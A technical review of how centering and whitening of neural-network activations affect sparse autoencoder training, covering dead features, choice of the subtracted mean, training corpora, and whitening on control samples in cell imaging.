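For $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42. At $\gamma = 8$, $C/\gamma$ is about 0.53, so the formulas give $\Phi(-0.53) \approx 30\%$ for features whose scores are always negative and $\Phi(1.89) \approx 97\%$ for features that never reach the top $k$. The 97% includes the 30%, since a feature whose score is always negative can't reach the top $k$. Only about 240 of the 8,192 features would start alive. As $\gamma$ grows further, the two rates approach 50% and 99.2%.

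The formulas have no fitted parameters and work well on real activations. Across 454 model-layer combinations from language, vision, protein and genomic models, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. The ReLU formula overestimates deaths in some protein-model layers, where rare inputs produce much larger scores than a Gaussian would and keep some features alive.

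A few very long activations inflate $\sigma$ and make $\gamma$ misleadingly low, even though rescaling a token's whole activation does not change the ranking of its scores. Simon and colleagues therefore normalize each token's activation before computing $\gamma$. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, skipping this step reversed the relationship between $\gamma$ and feature death, giving a correlation of −0.61 across layers.

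### Why training is slow to repair the offset

The bias $b$ could in principle learn the mean during training, which would make centering unnecessary. Simon and colleagues tested this on synthetic activations. At $\gamma = 20$, most features that TopK had excluded because others scored higher recovered within about 200,000 steps, as the strengths of the higher-scoring features fell. Features with permanently negative scores recovered far more slowly, and never recovered when the team froze the bias.

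The bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps when $\gamma$ was at most 5. It reached about 90% after 2 million steps when $\gamma$ was around 20, and only 50–70% when $\gamma$ was 30 or more. Encoder weights multiply the input, so a larger mean gives them larger gradients, while the gradient on the bias does not grow with the mean. The active features therefore learn to reconstruct the mean first, leaving little error to move the bias. When all features were frozen, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps.

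$\gamma$ determines how many features start dead, and the absolute length of the mean affects how long they stay dead. AlphaFold3 and the ninth layer of the protein model ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and about 98% of features start dead in both. But AlphaFold3's mean is 160 times as long as ESM3's, and after the same amount of training, 98% of its features were still dead, compared with 83% for ESM3.

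### What centering gains

The remedy is to set $b$ to the center of the activations before training, which is equivalent to subtracting that center from every input. Centering reduced the share of features that started out dead from 83% to almost zero on ESM3, and from 98% to less than 5% on AlphaFold3.

More live features help only if they are meaningful, so Simon and colleagues also checked what the features represent. On synthetic data with known directions and $\gamma = 40$, they matched each true direction to the most similar learned feature and averaged the cosine similarities. The centered SAE scored 0.97 and the uncentered one 0.38. Random directions would score about 0.35 in their standard synthetic setup, which has 100 features in 50 dimensions, so the uncentered SAE had recovered almost nothing.

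The result on real activations is less dramatic but probably more important. In a middle layer of ESM3 with $\gamma$ of about 8, a centered SAE with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, where a concept counts as captured if at least one feature detects it well. An uncentered SAE captured only 73, even though it had four times as many features (8,192).

Centering changed little in GPT-2 and Pythia, where $\gamma$ is low, and the team could train an SAE without dead features in every language model they tested. Similar language models are therefore unlikely to show these large gains, although centering still determines what zero represents. Centering alone was not enough in Evo1, a genomic model in which four principal components hold 99% of the variance. Removing the remaining dead features there required whitening.

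### Corpus mean or geometric median

Let $m$ be whatever vector the researcher subtracts. The constant part of each score becomes $w_i \cdot (\mu_T - m)$, where $\mu_T$ is the mean of the target data, so the severity that remains is

$$\gamma_{\text{left}} = \frac{\|\mu_T - m\|}{\|\sigma\|}.$$

At $\gamma_{\text{left}} = 1$, the ReLU formula predicts that about one feature in 100,000 dies, so a slightly wrong mean is harmless to the dictionary, though it may still be the wrong baseline for the researcher's question.

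Researchers usually subtract the mean activation over the training corpus. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) subtracts this mean so that features capture variation around the average rather than a shared offset, and uses the same vector in every later analysis. Recomputing the mean for each test set could make the same image patch activate different features depending on the other images in the set.

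A few extreme tokens can pull the arithmetic mean away from all the other tokens. The first token of a text is often extreme. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) studied a robot-control model that includes a language model, in which every input begins with a special beginning-of-sequence token. It reports that one entry of this token's activation was 1,049 to 3,784 times the median entry across most layers.

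Because of such entries, short reference texts can do harm that long ones from the same source would not. Suppose that one entry is 2,000 on the first token and averages zero on the rest, and that the activation has 2,048 entries with a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary tokens. In texts of 1,000 tokens, the first token raises the mean of that entry by 2, which is negligible relative to a $\|\sigma\|$ of about 45. In texts of 20 tokens, it raises the mean by 100, so centering gives every ordinary token a false offset of −100 and a $\gamma_{\text{left}}$ of about 2.2. The TopK formula is only rough at a value this low, but it implies that about two-thirds of the features would start out unable to activate on ordinary tokens.

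Simon and colleagues avoid the problem with the geometric median, the point $m$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \|x_i - m\|.$$

The arithmetic mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so a token a thousand times as far away pulls on it a thousand times as hard. The geometric median minimises the sum of unsquared distances, so every token pulls on it with the same force. Up to half of the tokens could be corrupted without moving the geometric median arbitrarily far. The team computed it from only 500 tokens.

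In 15 of 19 models, the arithmetic mean and the geometric median nearly coincided. In the other four, a few tokens with extreme activations made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the median. The table shows the share of features dead at initialization in each of those four models, measured at the layer where the choice between mean and median mattered most.

| Model | No centering | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median |
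|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B (vision) | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B (vision) | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT (language) | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large (language) | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four layers, subtracting the arithmetic mean was worse than not centering. These are the worst layers of the worst models, but the geometric median takes almost no compute, so there is little reason to risk using the arithmetic mean.

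Discarding the first token, another common fix, is less reliable. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found extreme activations in the same entries at both the beginning-of-sequence token and some tokens in the middle of the input. The positions of the middle tokens are not known in advance, so a rule based on position would miss them.

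The reference and target texts should also begin in the same way. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) examined attention sinks, tokens that draw a lot of attention regardless of their meaning and often coincide with extreme activations. If a model was always trained with a beginning-of-sequence token, removing that token at test time removed the sink, but a model trained without one still formed a sink at the first token. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), adding the token left the locations of extreme activations unchanged in two LLaMA-2 models but moved some of them to the token in Mixtral-8x7B. A mean computed from texts with the token may therefore fit texts without it poorly, and the size of the error depends on the model.

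Leaving extreme tokens out of the estimate probably loses little of interest. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that massive activations produce nearly constant representations across layers, and compares them to hidden parameters of the model. Because their representations barely change, these tokens carry little information about whether a letter is sad.

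### A mean for each position or domain

Subtracting a single mean shifts every token's activation by the same amount. A researcher could instead compute a separate mean for each token position and subtract the mean for position 12 from the twelfth token of each sequence. If the first token has the same anomaly in every sequence, this removes it exactly, along with everything else that depends only on position.

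Position can add a lot of variation to activations. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* plotted the average feature activation at each position in GPT-2 small and found that it rose and fell in a regular wave. Shuffling the model's position signals or setting them to zero made the wave disappear. Subtracting a separate mean at each position removes the wave, but this helps only if position is a nuisance for the question being studied.

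Position can also be confounded with content. Nearly every letter opens with a greeting, so the mean for the first few positions contains the greeting, and subtracting that mean removes the greeting from the SAE's input. Per-position means are also noisier than one overall mean, because 32 texts of 1,024 tokens provide 32,768 activations for the overall mean but only 32 for each position.

Subtracting a separate mean for each domain, such as medical text or computer code, carries a similar risk. It removes the average difference between domains, along with any signal that is more common in one of them. In the earlier example, centering the two collections of letters separately produced readings of 5 and 9 for equally sad letters.

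A domain mean is more useful when someone applies an existing SAE to a new kind of text. The SAE still carries the old corpus's mean in its bias. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, keep the encoder and adjust only the decoder to the new texts. Their refitted bias is

$$b = \bar{h} - W_{\text{dec}}\,\bar{z},$$

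where $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation on the new texts, $\bar{z}$ is the mean vector of feature strengths and $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds the feature directions as columns. This makes the average reconstruction equal the average activation in the new domain. The complete method matched or beat full retraining on tests of whether the features reflect what the model uses.

Lim and colleagues attribute the original mismatch to a rotation of the directions that the model uses most. They find those directions from the average of $hh^\top$, which equals the covariance plus $\mu\mu^\top$. A change in the mean alone can therefore look like a rotation, and some of the mismatch may come from the mean. Their method also rotates and refits the feature directions, so we can't tell from its success how much the new bias contributes. Because the encoder stays fixed, the method can't revive features that are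 dead on the new texts.

### The mean of a control set

Subtracting the mean of a control set, such as untreated cells or neutral letters, leaves the signal shared by all the target activations as a constant offset in the data. This offset also contributes to $\gamma_{\text{left}}$. If the sad letters differ from the controls only in mood, the offset is probably too small to kill many features. But if they also differ in language or format, it could be large enough to cause the dead features that centering should prevent.

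The researcher can avoid this conflict by initializing the SAE's bias at the geometric median of the sad letters, which keeps the features alive, and separately recording how that median differs from the median of the neutral letters. The shared sadness won't appear as a feature, so she has to look for it in the recorded difference.

### A thought experiment with chat transcripts

Suppose the chat format adds the same vector $c$ to every activation in a chat transcript, and web text lacks this vector. A researcher trains a ReLU SAE only on chat transcripts and subtracts their mean activation. That mean includes $c$, so the bias accounts for the format and no feature needs to represent it. A search through the dictionary for a "chat" feature will then find nothing, even though the model represents the format on every token.

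Now she keeps the same transcripts but subtracts the mean activation on web text. Every activation then has an offset of $c$, which the SAE can represent with a feature that is active on every token. Training could still move $c$ into the bias, which would avoid that feature's sparsity penalty. But Simon and colleagues found that features capture a large offset well before the bias does, so the feature may persist through any practical amount of training.

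If the training data contain both formats, the outcome depends on their proportions. Let $p$ be the share of tokens from chat transcripts. The SAE can leave $c$ out of the bias and add it with a feature on chat tokens, at an average penalty of $\lambda p\|c\|$. It can also put $c$ into the bias and subtract it with a feature on web tokens, at an average penalty of $\lambda(1-p)\|c\|$. The penalty is therefore lower with a "chat" feature when chat tokens are the minority and with a "web text" feature when they are the majority, even though the model is the same in both cases.

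Real formats do not add exactly the same vector everywhere, and no experiment described here varies the mean while holding the training texts fixed. But researchers already use the effect. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) converted several medical datasets to one uniform format so that their SAEs would not have to use features to represent the structure of the text. Similarly, every image in Sharma's dataset shows an aircraft, so the subtracted mean includes whatever all aircraft images have in common.

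### The training corpus as a reference

If a researcher doesn't choose a reference distribution, the training corpus serves as one. It supplies the mean and also determines which concepts get a feature in the dictionary. If a concept occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens with strength $a$, a feature for it reduces the average squared error by roughly $pa^2$. Because this reduction is proportional to $p$, a concept that is rare in the corpus may get no feature.

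Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) showed this with refusals in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two SAEs on the same small chat model, one on web text from the Pile and one on real chatbot conversations. They put the web text in the chat format too, so the two datasets differed mainly in content. They then used each SAE's features to approximate a known direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. One feature from the conversation SAE did this about as well as 32 from the web-text SAE.

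The SAE's training corpus mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations from conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations from web text. The team trained only one SAE of each kind, on one small model, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

O'Neill and colleagues found a similar benefit in medicine. They trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models only on medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope, a set of general-purpose SAEs. The medical SAEs also had features for specific concepts such as infectious mononucleosis.

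To measure how much whole dictionaries differ, *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* trained SAEs with 12,288 features on GPT-2 small and counted how many features in one SAE had a close match in another. One of the training corpora, TinyStories, is a collection of simple synthetic stories, while the others consist largely of web text.

| What differs between the two SAEs | Features with a match |
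|---|---|
| TinyStories or RedPajama | 6% |
| TinyStories or the Pile | 11% |
| TinyStories or OpenWebText | 15% |
| OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
| The Pile or RedPajama | 29% |
| Random seed only | 55–56% |

Changing the corpus clearly had a larger effect than changing the random seed that sets the initial weights. Some of this difference may come from the mean. The author did not initialize all the biases at a geometric median, and suggests that doing so might make dictionaries more consistent.

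The seed comparison is essential because dictionaries differ a lot even when only the seed changes. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of features were shared between seeds in an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. In that setting, a 30% overlap between dictionaries trained on two different corpora would not be evidence that the corpus mattered.

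Differences between SAEs can also come from the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens from the same source. On Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features matched closely with 5 million tokens, and 29% did with 50 million. Reconstruction at the smaller sizes was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, so a good reconstruction score does not show that the features are stable. Someone who compares an SAE trained on a small collection of letters with a large public SAE will see differences that have nothing to do with letters.

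The sampling method also matters. Ghosh and colleagues tried choosing activations that lie far apart instead of at random, which shifted the training data towards unusually long activation vectors. A language model described the resulting features more accurately in 79% of comparisons, but random sampling gave better reconstructions.

Training an SAE on a corpus that is foreign to the model seems to make its features less stable, but Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, found no evidence that a model's own text is a better reference than ordinary web text. They trained SAEs on text that each model generated from only a beginning-of-sequence token. On Pythia 2.8B, 29% of features were shared between seeds, compared with 13–22% for three collections of instructions, which this model had not been trained to follow. On five other models, however, the Pile gave more reproducible features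 than the model's own text every time, though often by a small margin. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is diverse enough to cover what these models know.

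## Whitening on all of a model's activations

Whitening evens out the variance, which centering leaves unchanged. The simplest reference is a general sample of the activations under study, so the reference distribution and the target data are the same.

### Image patches

Researchers whitened data for sparse dictionaries long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a dictionary from small patches of whitened natural photographs. Its elements looked like short edges at various positions and angles, similar to the patterns that cells in the early visual cortex respond to.

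Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014) show in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* how much the preprocessing contributes to such a result. They learned 256 dictionary elements from 400,000 patches, once with only centering (subtracting each patch's average brightness) and once with whitening. The centered patches gave both edge-like elements and smooth ones that capture gradual shading, while the whitened patches gave only edge-like ones.

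Without whitening, smooth patterns dominate the squared error because the power of a natural image at spatial frequency $f$ falls roughly as $1/f^2$. A pattern with ten times as many stripes has about a hundredth of the power. Whitening cancels this difference. The smooth elements learned without whitening also described real structure, since photographs contain gradual shading, but whitening changed which real structure the dictionary described.

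### An experiment with 20 pairs of SAEs

Sarawatula and Klindt tested the same idea on language models. They used layer 8 of Pythia-160M, whose activations have 768 entries, and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They estimated the whitening map from 20,480 activations for Pythia and 32,768 for Gemma, then kept it fixed. They computed the loss after mapping each reconstruction back to the original space.

The SAEs had 16,384 or 65,536 features. The ReLU SAEs used three different L1 penalties, and the TopK SAEs kept 80 or 160 features active. There were 12 pairs of ReLU SAEs and 8 pairs of TopK SAEs, each with one whitened and one ordinary SAE. Both SAEs in a pair trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

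The team scored them with *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used benchmark suite. Three of its measures concern interpretability:

- **Sparse probing** tests whether single features match known concepts. For each labelled concept, the benchmark picks the most informative feature and trains a classifier on its strength alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) lists 35 such tasks, including a person's profession, the language of a text and the topic of a news story.
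- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** tests whether deleting features can remove a bias. The benchmark trains a probe for profession on data in which profession and gender always coincide, so the probe partly learns gender. It then sets the $N$ features most associated with gender to zero and tests the probe on balanced data.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** tests whether features are specific to one concept. The benchmark trains a probe for each of several professions, deletes the $N$ features that matter most to one probe, and checks whether the other probes still work.

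If $A_{\text{biased}}$ and $A_{\text{deleted}}$ are the biased probe's accuracies before and after the deletion, and $A_{\text{fair}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on unbiased data, then

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{deleted}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{fair}} - A_{\text{biased}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the deletion recovered all the accuracy lost to the bias, and 0 means it recovered none. TPP is the fall in the targeted probe's accuracy minus the average fall for the other probes. Sarawatula and Klindt used $N = 20$ for both metrics.

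| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Next-token prediction preserved | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |

Sparse probing improved by about 7% for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. SCR rose by 54% and TPP by 372% for ReLU SAEs, but neither changed significantly for TopK SAEs. Explained variance fell by about 5% for both types.

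The 372% increase is so large because the baseline was close to zero. In an ordinary ReLU SAE, deleting 20 features lowered the targeted probe's accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points more than it lowered the other probes' accuracy. Whitening raised this difference to 9.8 points, which is still below the 14.1 points of an ordinary TopK SAE. On SCR too, whitening improved ReLU SAEs but left them below ordinary TopK SAEs.

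### How far to trust the scores

Chanin (2026) tested the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advises against using SCR or TPP. With $N = 500$, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. On synthetic activations whose true features are known, with $N = 10$, TPP was uncorrelated with how well an SAE had recovered the true directions, and SCR ranked 11 of 35 trained SAEs above a perfect one.

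Random noise is a smaller worry. When Chanin evaluated the same Gemma SAE five times with different random seeds, TPP at $N = 20$ had a standard deviation of 0.016. The ReLU gain of 0.078, an average over 12 pairs, is well above that. So whitening probably changed something that affects TPP, but it is unclear whether the change was an improvement.

Sparse probing was a more reliable metric, correlating reasonably well with the recovery of true features. Chanin estimates that a difference of 0.035 between two SAEs is reliable even from a single run of each, and the gains from whitening were larger, at about 0.055.

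However, sparse probing tests only the encoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE so that every feature had the wrong direction, accuracy with five features per concept fell only from 0.858 to 0.857. The best-supported result is therefore that whitening makes the strengths of single features track labelled concepts more closely. Researchers can't infer from this score that whitening gives better directions for steering a model or for projecting out.

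### Why ReLU SAEs gained more

Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that ReLU SAEs can represent a concept with a varying number of features at different strengths, and that whitening stabilises these combinations. They think a TopK SAE has less to gain from whitening because it always keeps the same number of features and discards weaker ones that might still be informative. This explanation is possible, but they did not test it.

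A simpler explanation is that whitening changed how sparse the ReLU SAEs were. Sarawatula and Klindt used the same three L1 penalties with and without whitening, but whitening makes a given penalty weaker along high-variance directions and stronger along low-variance ones, so the number of active features could have risen or fallen. They do not report this number for the ReLU SAEs.

A change in sparsity could easily affect SCR and TPP. If an SAE spreads a concept over a hundred features, deleting 20 of them does little damage to the probe. An SAE with fewer active features might concentrate the same concept in ten, and both scores could rise even if its directions were no better. TopK SAEs have a fixed number of active features, and neither score changed significantly for them, as this explanation predicts. But it does not explain the gain in sparse probing, which was the same for ReLU and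 TopK SAEs. Explained variance also fell by about the same amount in both, which is weak evidence that sparsity did not change drastically. Comparing ReLU SAEs with equal numbers of active features would test this explanation directly.

Shrinking a dominant direction does not seem to be the main way whitening helps, because TopK SAEs should then have gained more than ReLU SAEs. Delisle and Tan found that TopK SAEs tend to rebuild the first principal component from many partly aligned features, whose other components cancel out. Each training run finds a different set of these features. On Pythia-160M, only 9% of the 50 most important features in a TopK SAE recurred in another run, compared with 96.5% in a ReLU SAE. An L1 penalty discourages this because partly aligned features must activate more strongly to reconstruct the same component.

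### The cost in reconstruction

Whitening lowered the scores for preserved next-token prediction by only 2–3%, but the scores without whitening were already close to the maximum of 1. Measured as the shortfall from 1, the damage more than doubled for ReLU SAEs, from 0.020 to 0.046, and tripled for TopK SAEs, from 0.010 to 0.032.

The drop is also some evidence against Sarawatula and Klindt's theory that whitening makes the optimisation problem easier, because after the same amount of training, the whitened TopK SAEs did worse on their own training objective. The fixed lengths of the decoder directions may explain part of this.

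Their supporting simulation is also simpler than an SAE in an important way. They mixed two sparse sources in two dimensions and tried about a million candidate dictionaries. Before whitening, the sparsest solutions were not the ones that recovered the true directions, but afterwards they were. Let the columns of $A$ be the true directions. If the sources are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the data have covariance $AA^\top$, and whitening gives

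$$(WA)(WA)^\top = W(AA^\top)W^\top = I.$$

For two sources in two dimensions, whitening makes the true directions perpendicular, so they are easy to separate. An SAE with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions can't have all its directions perpendicular, so whitening may help it much less.

Delisle and Tan tested whitening separately, on TopK SAEs with 64 active features. The table shows how whitening changed the share of variance left unexplained, in total and outside the first principal component.

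| Model | Total | Outside the first component |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +13% | −2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | +5% | −1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +142% | −39% |
| Gemma 2 2B | +12% | +1% |

The total error rose in every model, as in the other experiment. Qwen, however, predicted text better with the whitened SAE's reconstructions than with the ordinary SAE's, even though their total error was more than twice as large. In Qwen, a small relative error along the dominant first component adds more to the total error than a large improvement everywhere else removes. A fall in explained variance therefore doesn't prove damage, and the model's predictions are worth checking too.

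Most of the gain on Qwen seems to come from handling that one direction. When Delisle and Tan removed only the first component before training and restored it afterwards, the error outside it fell by 38%, almost as much as with whitening, and the total error also fell. The two methods were also similar in practice. To stabilise the whitening, the team added a constant equal to a ten-thousandth of the largest variance. In Qwen, this is roughly 300 times the average variance of the other 3,583 directions. Most of these directions therefore kept almost the same relative sizes, and whitening did little except shrink the few largest.

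### Amplified noise

Sarawatula and Klindt acknowledge that their whitening method gives equal weight to all directions, some of which may be noise. An SAE that uses features to represent noise has fewer left for concepts. Errors in the estimated covariance make this problem worse.

Mairal and colleagues grouped whitened image patches into 256 clusters. Some cluster centers looked like edges, but others were small checkerboards. The researchers suspect that the checkerboards are an artifact, because whitening amplifies such patterns from the principal components with the least variance.

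The meaning of noise is less obvious in a language model, which computes essentially the same activation each time it processes the same text. A low-variance direction could contain variation that doesn't affect later layers, or a weakly represented concept that the model uses. Variance alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

There are several possible remedies:

- **Dropping the weakest components.** For color patches, Mairal and colleagues kept only the components that together explain 99.5% of the variance. This rule would be disastrous for Qwen, where the first component alone passes the threshold. A researcher would have to set aside the dominant components before choosing a cutoff.
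- **Whitening partially.** Simon and colleagues replace each variance $\rho_i$ with $\rho_i^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha = 0$ leaves the variances unchanged and $\alpha = 1$ is full whitening. At $\alpha = 0.6$, a direction with a million times the variance of another still has about 250 times as much, so weak directions stay weak.
- **Training on the model's predictions.** Sarawatula and Klindt propose replacing the reconstruction loss with the model's own next-token loss, computed after inserting the SAE's output. An error along a direction that the model ignores would then cost nothing. They leave this to future work, along with combining whitening and denoising.

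*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) tried something close to the last remedy, but on existing SAEs from the benchmark suite. It fine-tuned them for 15 million tokens with a loss that combined reconstruction error and the change in the model's predictions. Sparse probing improved substantially for ReLU SAEs, but results across all measures and SAE types were mixed.

### When a few directions hold nearly all the variance

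The clearest case for whitening comes from Evo1, a genomic model in which 4 of the 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance. Simon and colleagues found that, before training, 96% of the features in a TopK SAE were dead on the raw activations, 73% after centering and none after whitening. After training, about 58% of the features in the centered SAE were still dead.

These features die even though the activations no longer have an offset. After centering, feature $i$ starts with a score of $w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$, whose variance across inputs is

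$$w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_i.$$

If four components hold nearly all of $\Sigma$, the variance of a feature's score depends almost entirely on how well $w_i$ aligns with those four. All the scores then rise and fall with the same few signals. A poorly aligned feature may follow the same signal as a well-aligned one but with smaller swings, so it never reaches the top $k$. Whitening gives every random direction the same variance, so poor alignment no longer puts a feature at a disadvantage.

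With partial whitening, the last dead features disappeared at $\alpha \approx 0.6$, so full whitening was not necessary. Scaling each entry by its own standard deviation left 49% of the features dead.

Per-entry scaling can work in other models. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on FLUX.1, an image generator with 12 billion parameters. Without normalization, more than 99% of the features were dead, although the SAEs could still explain over 60% of the variance. Whitening reduced the share of dead features to less than 30%, and subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation worked about as well. This is probably because the high-variance directions in FLUX.1 line up with individual entries, whereas those in Evo1 probably run across many entries.

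Problems as severe as Evo1's seem to be rare. Simon and colleagues found milder cases in early layers of four other vision and protein models, where 21–26% of features were dead after centering and none after whitening. To predict such cases, they compute the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that share the variance:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j \rho_j}.$$

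They recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. This threshold works better as a warning than as a rule, because in their own results, centering alone left less than 3% of the features dead in three of the eight models that had a layer below 2%.

The 0% figure for whitened activations describes SAEs before training, and a live feature may not be meaningful. Simon and colleagues also caution that high-variance directions may contain more of the structure worth studying. They mention a method that leaves the data unchanged and initializes the features in the high-variance directions, but on Evo1 it prevented feature death only when all the features started in one or two dimensions.

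### Why this reference treats signal and nuisance alike

Whitening on the target data gives every direction equal variance, so it doesn't single out the interesting ones. If a collection of letters varied greatly in sadness but only slightly in length, whitening would shrink the differences in sadness and amplify those in length.

An SAE can still find sadness in whitened data, because whitening removes only correlations and differences in variance. A concept that is absent from most tokens and strong on a few still has an unusual distribution, which an SAE is well suited to finding. But nuisance variation can be sparse too. For example, the citation tokens that gave high readings on emotion vectors are rare and distinctive, so an SAE is as likely to learn a feature for them as for a rare emotion.

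No amount of data from the same source would change this, because the covariance of the letters combines variation in sadness with variation in length. To separate them, the researcher needs a reference in which length varies but sadness does not.

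## Whitening on control samples only

Cell biologists have a reference of this kind on almost every plate. A plate is a tray of small wells. In a drug screen, most wells receive a drug and a few receive only the solvent. The cells in those few wells serve as negative controls because they show technical variation and natural differences between cells but no drug effects.

### Typical variation normalization

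Ando, McLean and Berndl (2017), in *Improving Phenotypic Measurements in High-Content Imaging Screens*, introduced a way to whiten on these cells, which they named typical variation normalization (TVN). They used an image network that Google had trained on about 100 million consumer photographs and no microscope images. From a crop centered on one cell, it computes 64 numbers for each of three stains, which together form a vector with 192 entries. TVN then has four steps:

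1. Compute the mean and all 192 principal components of the untreated cells in the whole experiment.
2. Subtract that mean from every cell's vector, treated or not, rotate the result onto the components, and divide each coordinate by the untreated cells' standard deviation.
3. For each batch $b$, compute the covariance $\Sigma_b$ of its untreated cells in the new coordinates.
4. Transform every cell in the batch so that the covariance of its untreated cells matches that of all untreated cells in the experiment.

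The first two steps are PCA whitening with untreated cells as the reference. After step 2 the untreated cells as a whole have covariance $I$, so in its simplest form step 4 multiplies each vector by $\Sigma_b^{-1/2}$, which whitens the batch again on its own controls. Step 4 uses only the covariance, so it does not remove a shift in a batch's mean, and it can even enlarge the shift when the batch's cells lie close together. Ando and colleagues found that the center of all untreated cells was still far from the cells on any individual plate.

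They tested TVN on breast cancer cells treated with 38 compounds at various doses, for a total of 103 treatments. Each compound has one of 12 mechanisms of action, or ways of affecting the cell. For each treatment, they averaged the vectors of its cells and found the most similar treatment that used a different compound. The two treatments shared a mechanism in 96% of cases. When they also excluded matches from the same batch, TVN's accuracy was 95%, while that of an earlier method based on factor analysis fell from 94% to 77%. The two methods use different image features, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to TVN alone.

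A second test is more informative about nuisance variation. The team replaced every treatment with an untreated well from the same row of the plate and ran the matching again. With no drug present, accuracy should have been at chance, about 9%. It was 11% with TVN, 16% with factor analysis and 23% with a simple average of handcrafted features. The two older methods had evidently been getting some of their matches from technical variation.

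The team also examined which components carried the signal. Batches differed most along the components with the most variance. When those were removed first, accuracy stayed above 90% even with only 20–30% of the variance remaining. Removing the lowest-variance components first lowered accuracy to well below 90% while more than 75% of the variance remained. In many other applications, analysts would have discarded these low-variance components as noise.

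### Dictionary learning on cell images

Donhauser and colleagues applied control whitening to dictionary learning. They studied two masked autoencoders, networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of an image. Both were trained on microscope images of cells with particular genes switched off, and the larger one has 1.9 billion parameters. For each image crop, the team averaged the activations of all patches at an intermediate layer into one vector, which has 1,664 entries in the larger model. They trained dictionaries of 8,192 features on 40 million such vectors. Their controls were images of unperturbed HUVECs, a type of human blood vessel cell.

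They describe the controls as a form of weak supervision, in which nobody has to label the cell cycle or other common sources of variation. If a direction dominates the variation among unperturbed cells, it probably does not represent the effect of a perturbation, so the loss should give it less weight.

Besides TopK SAEs, they trained dictionaries with a new algorithm called iterative codebook feature learning (ICFL), which has no trained encoder. For each whitened vector, scaled to unit length, it works as follows:

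1. Find the five dictionary directions with the largest dot products with the vector.
2. Choose the strengths of these five that reconstruct the vector best, and subtract the result.
3. Repeat both steps on what is left, for 20 rounds in total, so that at most 100 features are active.
4. Hold the strengths fixed and adjust the dictionary by gradient descent on the reconstruction error.

The early rounds remove the dominant features, so later rounds can detect features that the dominant ones would have overshadowed. Every 100 training steps, the algorithm also replaces one direction in each nearly parallel pair with a random direction.

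The team evaluated the dictionaries on five classification tasks. Two of the tasks involve single genes, one using siRNA, which partly or fully silences a gene, and the other using CRISPR, which cuts the gene's DNA. The gene groups are sets of knockouts of genes with related functions. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes on the original vectors, averaged over classes. It also gives the number of ICFL features whose selectivity exceeds 0.2 for at least one class. A feature's selectivity for a class is the share of that class's images on which the feature is active minus the share for all other images.

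| Task | Classes | Probe accuracy | Selective features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 23 | 97.2% | 455 |
| Experimental batch | 272 | 87.8% | 77 |
| Gene silenced by siRNA | 1,138 | 51.6% | 141 |
| Gene knocked out by CRISPR | 5 | 94.6% | 2 |
| Functional gene group | 39 | 32.1% | 37 |

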